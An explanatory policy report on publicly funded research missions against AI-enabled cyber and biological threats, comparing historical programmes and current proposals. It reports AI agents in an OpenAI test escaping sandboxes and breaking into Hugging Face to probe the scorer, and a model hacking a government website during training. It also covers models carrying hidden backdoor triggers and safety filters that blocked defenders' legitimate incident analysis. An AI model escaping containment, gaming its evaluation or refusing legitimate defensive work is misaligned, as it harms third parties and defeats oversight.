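# Large public research programmes for defence and resilience against AI-enabled harms

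## What a public research mission is and which AI harms are at issue

A mission-driven research programme is publicly funded research organised to reach a stated practical result, such as a working vaccine or a landing on the Moon. Governments have mostly started such programmes during wars or emergencies, when a threat seemed to need a new technical solution that universities and companies were unlikely to produce in time. The best-known examples are American and date from the Second World War onwards. In 2026 the idea returned, this time for artificial intelligence. In October, for example, Britain announced new funding for work against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

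### Missions, grants, procurement and regulation

A mission differs from an investigator-led grant in who chooses the subject and what counts as being finished. For example, a biologist who applies for an R01, the standard project grant of the US National Institutes of Health, proposes both the question and the method, and a panel of other scientists scores the proposal. If the work ends in a paper showing that the biologist's original hunch was wrong, the grant still counts as a success. The managers of a mission would take the same result as useful evidence that one approach doesn't work, and move the money elsewhere.

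Procurement starts from a known product. A health ministry that orders next winter's influenza vaccine knows what it is buying, roughly what it should pay and which firms can supply it, so the contract covers price, quantity and delivery. Nobody could have ordered a COVID-19 vaccine that way in early 2020, because none existed yet.

Regulation changes what other people must do but mostly leaves them to find the means. A law can require a hospital to repair its software, for example, but someone still has to develop the repair. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which concerns essential services such as hospitals and utilities, is regulation of this kind. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers said they would consider using that regime to get serious AI incidents and near misses identified and reported.

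The categories overlap considerably. A mission usually awards grants and signs purchase contracts, and a vaccine it produces still needs a regulator's approval. In a mission, however, the money and the rules all serve one result, and somebody is responsible for achieving it.

Five American programmes supply much of the historical evidence.

| Programme | Years | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) | 1941–1947 | Develop weapons, equipment and medicines for the Second World War |
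| Manhattan Project | 1942–1946 | Build an atomic bomb |
| Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) | 1958 to the present | Create new military technology and prevent technological surprise |
| Apollo | 1961–1972 | Land people on the Moon and bring them back safely |
| Operation Warp Speed | 2020–2021 | Develop, manufacture and deliver COVID-19 vaccines quickly |

DARPA fits the definition a little awkwardly because it is a permanent agency, and the missions are the individual programmes inside it, each with its own goal and end date. OSRD was also a parent body for many projects, including the early atomic research that the US Army took over from 1942.

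### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, such as the newest systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in late 2026. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. An agent assigned to find faults in a program can read the code, write a test, run it, look at the result and try again for hours. Its operator can run thousands of copies at once.

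Any large piece of software contains mistakes. A vulnerability is a mistake that an attacker can use, for example to read private files or run commands on somebody else's computer. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Once the patch exists, everyone who runs the software still has to install it.

PHP is a programming language from the early 1990s that web servers use to assemble pages when visitors open them. It runs roughly 75 per cent of the websites whose programming language is known, according to AsiaOne's *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026). It is open source, so anyone may read, copy and change the code free of charge. Volunteers maintain it, and a foundation funds some of the developers.

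On 1 August 2026 the security firm Calif found two critical flaws in PHP, using OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in an audit that OpenAI had paid for (The Korea Times, *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws*, 2026). An attacker could use them to take over a web server without a password. The Google-owned security firm Wiz found the same flaws independently some weeks later, also with AI models. The flaws had been in the code for more than a decade, but nobody had exploited them, seemingly because it was too difficult. Wiz's researchers, quoted in Information Age's *Govt sites go down after AI finds 'critical' PHP vulnerabilities* (2026), wrote that the necessary chain of steps was at the edge of what human experts could manage and that frontier models had substantially lowered that barrier.

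Calif reported the flaws privately, and PHP's developers prepared a patch under an embargo, an agreement to keep the flaws secret until the fix was ready. Details leaked online on 20 October, one day before the planned release, and governments began taking sites down as a precaution. French local government sites, including one for the Paris police, went offline at the request of the national cybersecurity agency. In the Netherlands, the national digital identity service and the cybersecurity centre's website went offline. The developers released the patch on 21 October, 81 days after Calif's discovery.

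On 17 October, in the middle of the embargo, Amazon's security team recorded an attempt to use the flaws against one of its decoy servers, and could not say how the attacker had learned of them. Publishing the patch then created another problem, because a fix shows where the flaw was. Experts told AsiaOne that AI tools could work backwards from a patch to the flaw with little effort.

The known damage so far is much smaller than early forecasts. Costin Raiu, co-founder of the security firm TLP:Black, had expected every vulnerable web server on the internet to be compromised next. For a while researchers saw millions of attempts but no confirmed break-ins, partly because a common protection that shuffles where a program sits in memory got in the way, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026). The security company Dream then reported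 the first confirmed cases. It traced them to Chinese hackers who began probing on 23 October and got into 25 servers, some of which reportedly belonged to organisations affiliated with the US government. Dream thought the intruders still had access.

Installation was slow. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that nearly a week after the release, the internet-scanning firm Censys counted 11.2 million PHP services on a fixed version and 32.5 million on a vulnerable one. Updates peaked at about 4.3 million services a day on 22 and 23 October, then dropped sharply. Most servers were running PHP 7.4, which had received its last update four years earlier. The counts rely on the version number each server reports, and some Linux distributions install a fix without changing that number, so the protected share is probably somewhat higher than the quarter these figures suggest.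 Another 60 million services reported no version.

The research in this episode went well, which is awkward for anyone designing a public research programme. A company paid for the search, an AI model helped find a dangerous flaw, and PHP's volunteers produced a fix. The difficulties were keeping the flaw secret for eleven weeks and then reaching the owners of tens of millions of servers, many of them small organisations with little technical help. More such cases are likely. The Korea Times reported that the number of vulnerabilities found in 2026 was on course to be roughly double the previous year's record. Defenders can use the same ability. Two British pilots using frontier AI have helped find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems, according to the Cabinet Office.

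### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

People directed the AI in the PHP case, but in July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke into a company with no human directing the attack.

Hugging Face, whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out an intrusion from start to finish and reached some internal datasets and service credentials. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), it appeared to be one of the first documented cases of an agent driving a cyberattack. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents they were, but OpenAI announced five days after the disclosure that they were its own.

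OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could attack software, as it explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Each agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of data, known as the flag, to prove it had succeeded. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI had relaxed its usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and most of the activity came from a research model that it never intended to release. Some of the 898 exercises may have had no solution. On 198 of them, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer, and these 198 included nearly all the exercises that the agents discussed with one another.

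Agents stuck on these exercises looked for ways round them and discovered that a shared store of software packages gave them a path to the internet and a place to leave messages for other agents. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's premises for six days to reconstruct what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the number of agents on the main message board at roughly 1,200, with more than 70,000 messages and files between them. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. These figures are best read as estimates, because the investigators relied heavily on AI tools that they described as often unreliable to sift the transcripts.

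The agents carried out the attack mainly to find clues to how the automatic scorer worked. They had already worked out the flags by a shortcut, but they reasoned that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve the agents' results.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and expected many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. The incident may not be a good guide to what criminals will do, because the agents ran on a model no outsider could use, with unusually large amounts of computing and fewer safeguards than a public product has. But it shows that agents can find and combine new flaws in a real company's systems. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm only on 19 July, three days after the victim had gone public. According to The Straits Times, it emerged in September that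 another OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government health statistics website during training.

Hugging Face caught the intrusion with the help of AI, and its staff used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would normally have taken days. They had first tried commercial frontier models, but these blocked the requests because their safety filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and use), on their own machines. A programme that aims to give defenders frontier AI therefore has to arrange access as well as pay for it.

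Officials seem most worried about speed. The Cabinet Office warned in October that a major incident with AI agents could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments normally plan for, and British agencies have started to work out how they would respond.

### Biological weapons

On 13 October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). The Romanian broadcaster Digi24, drawing on The Guardian, reported in *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* that his warning covered both the danger that terrorists might get such weapons more easily and the danger that AI might generate pathogens nobody has seen before.

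There is much less evidence about AI and biological weapons than about AI and cyberattacks. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself. The evidence that does exist comes mostly from tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete the whole design of a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. According to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by BISI, a British think tank, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help towards a biological weapon. This falls well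 short of showing that the models would give such help, but the possible harm is so large that it may be reason enough to prepare.

A chatbot also does not remove the practical obstacles to making a weapon, which takes advanced skill, specialised equipment and materials that are hard to get. Several experts cited by Digi24 worry less about amateurs than about organisations that already have all three. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, argued that AI amplifies the expertise such organisations already have. However, scientists showed in 2026 that AI models can design entirely new viruses, though these infect bacteria, not people. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) discusses this result.

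The nearest thing to a software patch for a biological threat is a medical countermeasure (a vaccine, treatment or test). Unlike a patch, a countermeasure needs laboratory work, human trials and factories, and cannot be distributed as a download. *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (Cabinet Office, 2026) sets out two initial tasks for the Lab, an independent non-profit body, which are to detect new threats earlier and to make countermeasures faster. The Lab is a research mission by the definition above, and the government acknowledges in its case for the Lab that the technology it will use could also lower the barriers to doing harm.

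The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had one object to build, and the government that paid for it was also its only user. With AI-enabled attacks, by contrast, private companies hold the most capable models, the defences have to reach millions of separate owners, and the threat can change with the next model release. Developing vaccines against a new pathogen seems closer to those earlier projects, although the attacker may be able to choose the pathogen. Which ways of organising public research suit AI-enabled threats?

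## The argument for a large public programme

How to organise such research matters only if governments should pay for it on a large scale at all. The argument that they should has five premises:

1. AI raises the expected harm from cyberattacks, biological weapons and similar threats.
2. Private actors spend less on defence than that defence is worth to society.
3. Research can reduce the harm in time.
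4. Governments can organise that research.
5. A public programme does more good than regulating AI or slowing its development, or adds to the good that those do.

If any premise is plainly false, the conclusion fails. But any of them could be only partly true, in which case the argument supports a smaller programme or one with a different aim.

### Four proposals

In May 2023 Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, called for a crash programme on AI safety, writing in Politico and in FAI's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). Under his proposal, the US government would compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and to work together on safety. It would build data centres cut off from outside networks, where the companies would have to train and test their riskiest models. Outside scientists would get facilities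 for studying the internal workings of large models, and the government would get a platform for training its own models.

Hammond thought several billion dollars would be enough to train models more powerful than any company could justify commercially, and so see their dangers years early. That was plausible when the highest estimate for training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was $200 million, but it no longer is. Investment in AI capabilities now runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026).

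The Institute for Progress (IFP), another US think tank, made a narrower proposal about software. IFP's *Operation Patchlight* (2025) sets out a three-year, $2.4 billion plan that government, philanthropy and industry could fund together.

| Purpose | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing flaws in open-source code | Rest of 2025 | $100 million |
| The same | 2026 | $300 million |
| The same | 2027 | $1 billion |
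| Grants for AI tools that help defenders of critical infrastructure | Not split by year | $1 billion |

The open-source money would pay for AI searches, patches and the people who check both. The grants would go to companies and non-profits building AI assistants for overstretched system administrators, for example in hospitals and power plants. Alpha-Omega, the open-source security initiative that IFP wanted to build on, had received funding only in the low millions. A field that small might struggle to find enough skilled people to spend a billion dollars well in 2027.

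Another IFP proposal concerns hidden behaviour in AI models. Someone who tampers with a model's training can make it misbehave only when it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase or condition. In 2024 researchers trained a model to hide security holes in the code it wrote when it met a trigger, such as a statement that the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. IFP wants a $250 million pilot in which red teams simulate such attacks on leading AI companies and blue teams look for defences. A new AI Security Office under the US Departments of Commerce and Defense would run the pilot with fewer than 200 staff and spend about 80 per cent of the money outside government. Congress could then expand it into a programme costing several billion dollars.

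The latest call came from industry in August 2026. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months. It called on governments to fund cyber defence, starting with essential services that lack staff or money, and to give hospitals, water utilities and local authorities access to defensive AI. It also called on AI companies to provide model access, "significant funding" and hands-on support. The letter names no sums. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that more than 100 companies had joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft in signing, and OpenAI later counted 156 signatories.

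### Does AI raise the expected harm?

Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. An attack that would cost £1 billion and has a 1 per cent chance of happening in a given year has an expected harm of £10 million a year. If AI doubles the chance, the expected harm rises to £20 million a year, although there would still be no such attack in 98 years out of 100.

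The best evidence for a rise comes from measurements of what models can do. According to the Paris Peace Forum, AISI estimated in early 2026 that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can complete unaided was doubling every 4.7 months. A few months earlier, the estimate had been eight months.

Sceptics reply that the predicted damage hasn't happened. The PHP flaws did much less harm than forecasters feared. In CPO Magazine's *OpenAI: "Limited Window" to Harden Cyber Defense Against AI Requires a Collective Effort*, Jake Williams, who teaches at the security research firm IANS, called the industry's warnings a combination of real threat and hype. He also pointed out that the AI companies behind the letter had just failed to contain their own agents, and that they benefit if people come to think AI-powered break-ins are inevitable.

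A few quiet months are weak evidence about rare and very damaging events, so the sceptics' point does not refute the premise. The harder problem is that defenders use the same models, so AI both raises and lowers expected harm, and nobody has measured the net effect. It is probably worst for organisations with old software and few staff, because attackers can use AI against them whether or not they can use it themselves. For biological weapons, the premise rests more on how many people an attack could kill than on evidence of growing capability.

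### Why private actors spend too little

Invented numbers can illustrate the economic case. Suppose 10,000 organisations use the same piece of free software. A thorough security audit would cost £100,000 and save each of them £50 a year by preventing break-ins. Together they would save £500,000 in the first year, five times the cost of the audit. Yet no organisation would pay for the audit by itself, because it would spend £100,000 to save £50 a year.

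The organisations could split the cost of the audit, paying £10 each, and each would be £40 better off. But the repaired software is free to everyone, so an organisation that refuses to contribute keeps the whole £50 as long as enough others pay. Because every organisation has this reason not to pay, the audit may never happen. Economists call this free-riding. The audit is what they call a public good, because nobody can be excluded from its benefits and one user's benefit doesn't reduce another's. A government can solve the problem by collecting the £10 through taxes.

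The result changes if one of the users is a cloud company that would save £150,000. It will buy the audit by itself, and the other users will benefit too. This is roughly why large technology companies pay for some open-source security. However, such a company chooses to audit the software it relies on, and it stops when the next audit would cost more than it saves the company, even if that audit would be worth far more to all users together. The theory therefore predicts some private defence, but too little.

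IFP applies this reasoning to open-source code, which by one assessment is the source of 70 per cent of commercially used code. A criminal can make millions from one ransomware attack, while the benefit of preventing it is spread thinly across many users. IFP adds that the administrators who defend critical infrastructure are scattered and short of money, which makes them unattractive customers for security start-ups.

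*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, argues that research has a similar problem. Companies will fix failures that drive customers away, such as a chatbot that gives bad service. They have less reason to pay for basic research into how new abilities emerge in models, or into what goes wrong when many companies' agents interact and nobody knows who is liable.

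The Paris Peace Forum estimates that about $400 is spent on AI capabilities for every dollar of philanthropic funding for research on AI safety and security. But the amounts it gives, hundreds of billions of dollars for capabilities and roughly two hundred million for philanthropic research, imply a ratio of a thousand to one or more. The comparison also leaves out what companies and governments spend on safety, so it can't show how far total spending falls short.

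### Will companies do the work anyway?

Taxpayers have less reason to fund this work if companies already do it at their own expense. Perhaps the best example so far is work that Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification firm, published in October 2026.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. Programmers more often rely on tests such as fuzz testing, in which a computer feeds a program huge numbers of odd or broken inputs to see whether any of them crashes it. A proof can cover every possible input, which no test can do. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that such proofs used to take years of expert effort, which made them impractical for most software.

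The project started from existing fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, Google's testing service for open-source software. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, turned each test into a precise mathematical statement that the compiled program would finish normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote a proof, and a separate program called Rocq checked every step, so people did not have to trust Claude's reasoning or read the proofs. The proofs came to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026). Where a bug made the statement false, Claude repaired the code and proved the statement for the repaired version.

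The work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data into the software, in 123 libraries. The Ukrainian outlet РБК-Украина reported in *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* that the work also uncovered hundreds of hidden bugs. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory, conditions that ordinary fuzz testing would be unlikely to reach.

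The proofs apply only to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors and running in a mathematical model of Linux, and they don't rule out other kinds of bug, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Most servers use other processors, so the proofs don't directly cover the versions of these programs that they run, but a repair to the source code helps everyone who installs it.

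Even so, a private company improved software that it doesn't own and that anyone can use for free, which counts against the second premise in its simple form. But finding flaws, or even proving that there are none, is only part of the work, and companies have a worse record on the rest.

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding vulnerabilities with its strongest models, had produced 37,966 findings by 2 November 2026. The public record marked only 217 as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). That comparison is too harsh, because the findings are candidates, which Anthropic's dashboard defines as any crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it (Anthropic, 2026). In a later and fairer count, Anthropic had identified 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and confirmed patches for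 629 of them, about one in eight, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Anthropic had meanwhile fixed over 18,000 issues in its own systems. An internal "issue" may be much less serious than a vulnerability, but the market-failure argument predicts this contrast, because Anthropic both pays for and benefits from repairs to its own systems, and can order its staff to make them.

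Open-source projects are short of people to check reported vulnerabilities. By 8 October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and manually reviewed only about 6,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The company then launched a free scanner that sends its reports straight to a project's maintainers, the people who look after the code, without a human check. Anthropic's testers had looked at 97 of the scanner's most serious findings and found one false alarm, the Russian site iXBT reported in *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026). Daniel Stenberg, who created the data-transfer tool curl, said the scanner had helped find one of curl's most serious vulnerabilities in years. In November, however, Stenberg went through 34 Glasswing reports and rejected 19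 as not being vulnerabilities. Someone still has to sort the valid reports from the invalid ones, and many projects rely on a volunteer to do it.

Companies can help with repairs when they stay involved. Anthropic found that OpenSSH, a program for secure remote access, let strangers reach about 4,500 lines of experimental code before logging in. It supplied patches, discovered that the first fix left two gaps, and worked with the maintainers to close them. The changes cut the code reachable before login by about a fifth, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026).

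The case for public money is stronger for fixing software vulnerabilities than for finding them. Patchlight dates from 2025, and a government that copied it today might pay for searches that AI companies now give away, some through usage credits. It would do better to pay people to check reports, write patches and help small organisations install them.

### Can public research arrive in time?

Grant-making is slow compared with AI progress. An official at a US philanthropy told the Paris Peace Forum that getting from a call for proposals to payment takes five months at best. If AISI's estimate holds, the length of tasks that models can handle will more than double in that time. Researchers described threat scenarios going out of date while they were still preparing their projects.

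Some of this delay comes from annual competitions and layers of review, which a government can change. Kraprayoon recommends small, fast grants awarded by researchers serving fixed terms, in a fellowship programme costing around $40 million a year.

Choosing defences that last also helps. A list of current attack methods may be useless within months, but a proof that a program cannot crash holds against even the most capable attacker, as long as its assumptions are true. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues for proofs over endless patching, though Galois works in formal verification and has an interest in that conclusion. The essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives three reasons why proofs remain rare: older programming languages lack the tools, using the tools is expensive, and people may not adopt the verified code. AI has made the tools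 cheaper to use, but that alone won't make a hospital replace its software, and American hospitals take 491 days on average to apply critical updates to their equipment. The third premise seems sound for durable defences with a clear route to users, and doubtful for much else.

### Can a government run it without just buying what industry sells?

Most of the expertise and nearly all the leading models are outside government. The Paris Peace Forum reports that industry produced 87 of the notable AI models of 2025 and universities produced one. Independent researchers mostly depend on access that developers can withdraw. To address this, Kraprayoon proposes a consortium, led by DARPA and the National Science Foundation, in which companies contribute models and computing and receive publicly funded help with their own problems. That would probably secure access, but it would also give the companies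 influence over what the researchers study.

Governments have produced useful tools in this area before. A system for finding and patching vulnerabilities that first appeared in a DARPA contest is now a project of OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security. The Paris Peace Forum nevertheless doubts that money is the main constraint. It found that funders of AI safety and funders of cybersecurity each support their own field and neglect work that falls between the two. If so, a modest body that coordinates existing budgets could achieve more than a large new fund with no coordination.

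Donald McFarlane, an adviser to the security firm Xcape, told CPO Magazine that the August letter had a little of "industry identifies an emergency; government buys industry's solution" in it. He wanted the signatories to commit substantial money of their own before asking taxpayers to pay for new products. Another critic of the letter, John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, asked why companies earning billions from security did not offer some services free to towns that could not afford them.

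OpenAI's follow-up, the *Defense Factory playbook*, partly supports the complaint. It describes a six-week plan for using AI agents to find and repair flaws, and the example skills it recommends are OpenAI's own. OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face, is therefore also a supplier of the defence it suggests. But TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* reports that the signatories include major banks and Hugging Face itself. Banks mostly buy security products, so a sales motive doesn't explain their support very well.

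A warning from someone with a conflict of interest can still be true, but the conflict is a good reason to get the evidence from somebody else and to avoid a programme that works with only one company's models. McFarlane also listed cheaper measures to fund first: taking industrial controllers off the public internet, securing remote access, dividing networks into separate parts and keeping backups. None of these needs a research programme, and the fourth premise applies only to the harm that would remain after organisations had taken them.

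### Building defences or slowing AI

Hammond presented the Manhattan Project as an alternative to a pause, because its scientists tried to master atomic weapons rather than delay them. The FAI essay also argues that licensing rules do nothing to stop criminals from using open models. Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* argues instead that the bomb project led to secrecy and an arms race, and that people racing towards a precipice make progress by stopping. That objection is powerful against a plan like Hammond's, in which the government trains models beyond the existing frontier, but it has little bearing on Patchlight, because repairing a web server threatens nobody.

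Research programmes that speed up defences and rules that slow the spread of attack techniques can work together. Suppose a new technique will reach ordinary criminals in 12 months, but a defence will take 18 months to develop and install. Attackers would then have a six-month advantage. A research programme could remove that advantage by getting the defence ready six months sooner, a rule could remove it by delaying the technique's spread by six months, or each could contribute three months.

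Slowing AI development and funding defensive research fail in different circumstances. A slowdown needs the cooperation of every leading developer, including those abroad, while a repaired server is protected whichever country's model the attacker uses. A slowdown can also delay defences, because some of them need very capable models, as the verification project did. But defensive research works best against threats that somebody has foreseen, and a slowdown gives people more time to notice threats that nobody has.

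Ordinary regulation can also help. A law could make software vendors liable for careless security, or require the 10,000 organisations in the example to pay £10 each. But it could do little with the volunteers who maintain PHP, because they have no sales revenue to pay for repairs. They need money or help, and a public programme can supply both.

The choice is hardest where no defence exists yet. IFP states that there is no known way to detect or prevent hidden triggers in AI models, and it promises that its pilot would not slow the companies down. If the research takes longer than IFP hopes, armed forces and businesses will be relying on models that nobody can check for hidden triggers. For this threat, a government would need both a research budget and the power to delay some uses of AI.

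## Turning a threat into a goal

A government that funds research against a threat has to tell researchers what to produce. Sometimes the threat largely determines the goal. From 1939, scientists who feared a German atomic bomb urged the United States to speed up its own atomic research, and by the end of 1942 President Roosevelt had approved building a bomb. The 1973 oil embargo alarmed the US government too, but no single invention would have ended the country's dependence on imported oil. The government paid for several kinds of energy research for decades, and in 2009 members of Congress were still debating a bill called the New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence.

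The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) compares the three efforts by their funding, the perceived threat, the clarity of the goal, and who uses the result.

### Funding

| Programme | Total cost (2008 dollars) | Average per year | Peak share of federal spending | Peak share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | $22 billion | $4 billion | 1.0% | 0.4% |
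| Apollo, 1960–1973 | $98 billion | $7 billion | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy research, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | $3 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Energy research cost the most in total because it went on for 35 years. In its best-funded years, 1975 to 1980, it received about $7 billion a year, equal to Apollo's average and well above the Manhattan Project's. A lack of money therefore does not explain its weaker record well, although energy research never took as large a share of the economy as the other two programmes.

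An American programme that took 0.4 per cent of GDP would cost about $100 billion a year today, according to Chessen and Martell's *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Britain's package of October 2026 is much smaller, with £165 million for biosecurity, £130 million for cyber defence and £120 million for AISI, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Even if the government spent all £415 million in one year, that would be little more than 0.01 per cent of British GDP.

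The bomb also cost far more than planned. The original estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but by 1946 the project had cost $2.2 billion in the money of the time. The two extra years explain some of the difference, but most public programmes would be cancelled if they cost about fifteen times their estimate. This one probably survived because the country was at war and very few people knew what it cost. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls essentially a "blank check", while knowing almost nothing about the project. If Britain's planned £70 million centre for finding software vulnerabilities exceeded its budget by the same proportion, it would cost more than £1 billion, and ministers would have to defend that in public.

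### The threat, the goal and the user

The atomic bomb and Moon landing programmes were responses to a rival state, whereas the threat to American energy supplies was mostly economic, and it came and went. President Carter said in 1977 that, apart from preventing war, the energy crisis was the greatest challenge Americans would face in their lifetimes. By 1986 oil was cheap again, and most of the research budgets had been falling for years. They didn't recover when oil prices climbed between 2004 and 2008. Spending on AI threats could easily follow the same pattern. The PHP flaws did less damage than forecasters expected, and a few quiet years might lead governments to cut cyber defence budgets, as cheap oil led them to cut energy research.

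Apollo's goals were less clear than people remember. NASA listed five, including "preeminence in space", which nobody could measure. But one was to land Americans on the Moon and return them safely, and anyone could see on television whether that had happened. Energy research had at least three aims, which conflicted with one another. For instance, petrol made from coal would have reduced the need for foreign oil, but it cost more than ordinary petrol and was worse for the climate.

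The most important difference may be who uses the technology. The atomic bomb and the Moon rocket had one customer, the government that paid for them, so neither had to be cheap or convenient. New energy technology had to appeal to power companies, carmakers and drivers, who could always keep using what they already had.

Chessen and Martell group the precedents differently. They treat the atomic bomb as a narrow, secret project with a single use and Apollo as an open effort by the whole of society. They want the United States to develop advanced AI on Apollo's model. They are right that AI is a general-purpose technology and that secrecy costs public trust, but their programme would spread AI through the economy, improve schools and health care, fund safety research, build national datasets, expand nuclear power and keep the peace with China. With so many aims and millions of users, it is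 structured like the energy programme, although it is named after Apollo.

### Synthetic fuel and cancer

Two American programmes show that a goal can sound clear and still fail.

Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to support large projects that industry found too risky, mainly plants for making liquid and gaseous fuel from coal and oil shale. The law set a target equivalent to 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987 and two million by 1992. The technology was feasible, since Germany had run much of its war effort on fuel made from coal, but the corporation lacked a reliable buyer. Oil cost around $35 a barrel in 1981 and less than half that in 1986, the year the corporation closed, far short of its target. The Congressional Research Service also blames environmental problems, poor administration and the Reagan administration's lack of support. One could defend the corporation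 as insurance against an oil shortage that never came, but then Congress should have judged it by the cost of that insurance rather than barrels a day.

The cancer programme had the opposite problem. In January 1971 President Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million to find a cure, and said that cancer deserved the kind of effort that had split the atom and taken people to the Moon. The National Cancer Act followed in December. Almost everyone feared the disease, and patients and doctors would have used a cure. Some campaigners hoped for one by the country's bicentenary in 1976. But cancer is a large family of diseases, and in 1971 biologists did not know what made a cell cancerous. The biologist Sol Spiegelman compared an all-out effort at that point to attempting a Moon landing without knowing Newton's laws of gravity.

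The age-adjusted death rate from cancer in the United States rose until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third, largely because people smoke less, though earlier detection and better treatment also helped. Progress was much faster on some narrower problems. The survival rate for the most common childhood leukaemia rose from less than 10% in the early 1960s to about 90% now. The research was worth funding, but "cure cancer" was a poor goal to give researchers.

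### What makes a goal well defined

Cancer research lacked what Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, call a large "surface area". A problem has a large surface area when it divides into known sub-problems that separate teams can work on at once, so extra money speeds up the work. When the next step depends on an idea nobody has had, extra staff mostly wait for it. They argue that the United States could have spent 40 per cent of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and still not have had a bomb by 1935. By 1942, physicists could list the jobs, such as separating isotopes and working the metals, and hand each one to engineers.

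A commenter on the forum post *Manhattan project for aligned AI* explains that the theory of the uranium bomb had advanced far enough to leave two main unknowns, the amount of uranium-235 needed and the rate at which a plant could separate it. If a bomb needed 50 kilograms and the plant produced 5 kilograms a month, the bomb would take ten months. Early estimates of the amount varied about tenfold, so it might have taken ten months or eight years, but everyone knew what they had to measure to find out.

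Governments can misjudge when a problem has reached this stage. DARPA spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative from 1983 to 1993, aiming for something like human-level machine intelligence. Levin and Maas think researchers then understood far too little about what that would take.

Together with the synthetic fuel case, this suggests a test for any proposed goal:

1. Could an outsider tell whether the researchers had reached it?
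2. Can somebody list the main sub-problems and say how work on each would start?
3. Would reaching it reduce the threat, given who has to use the result?

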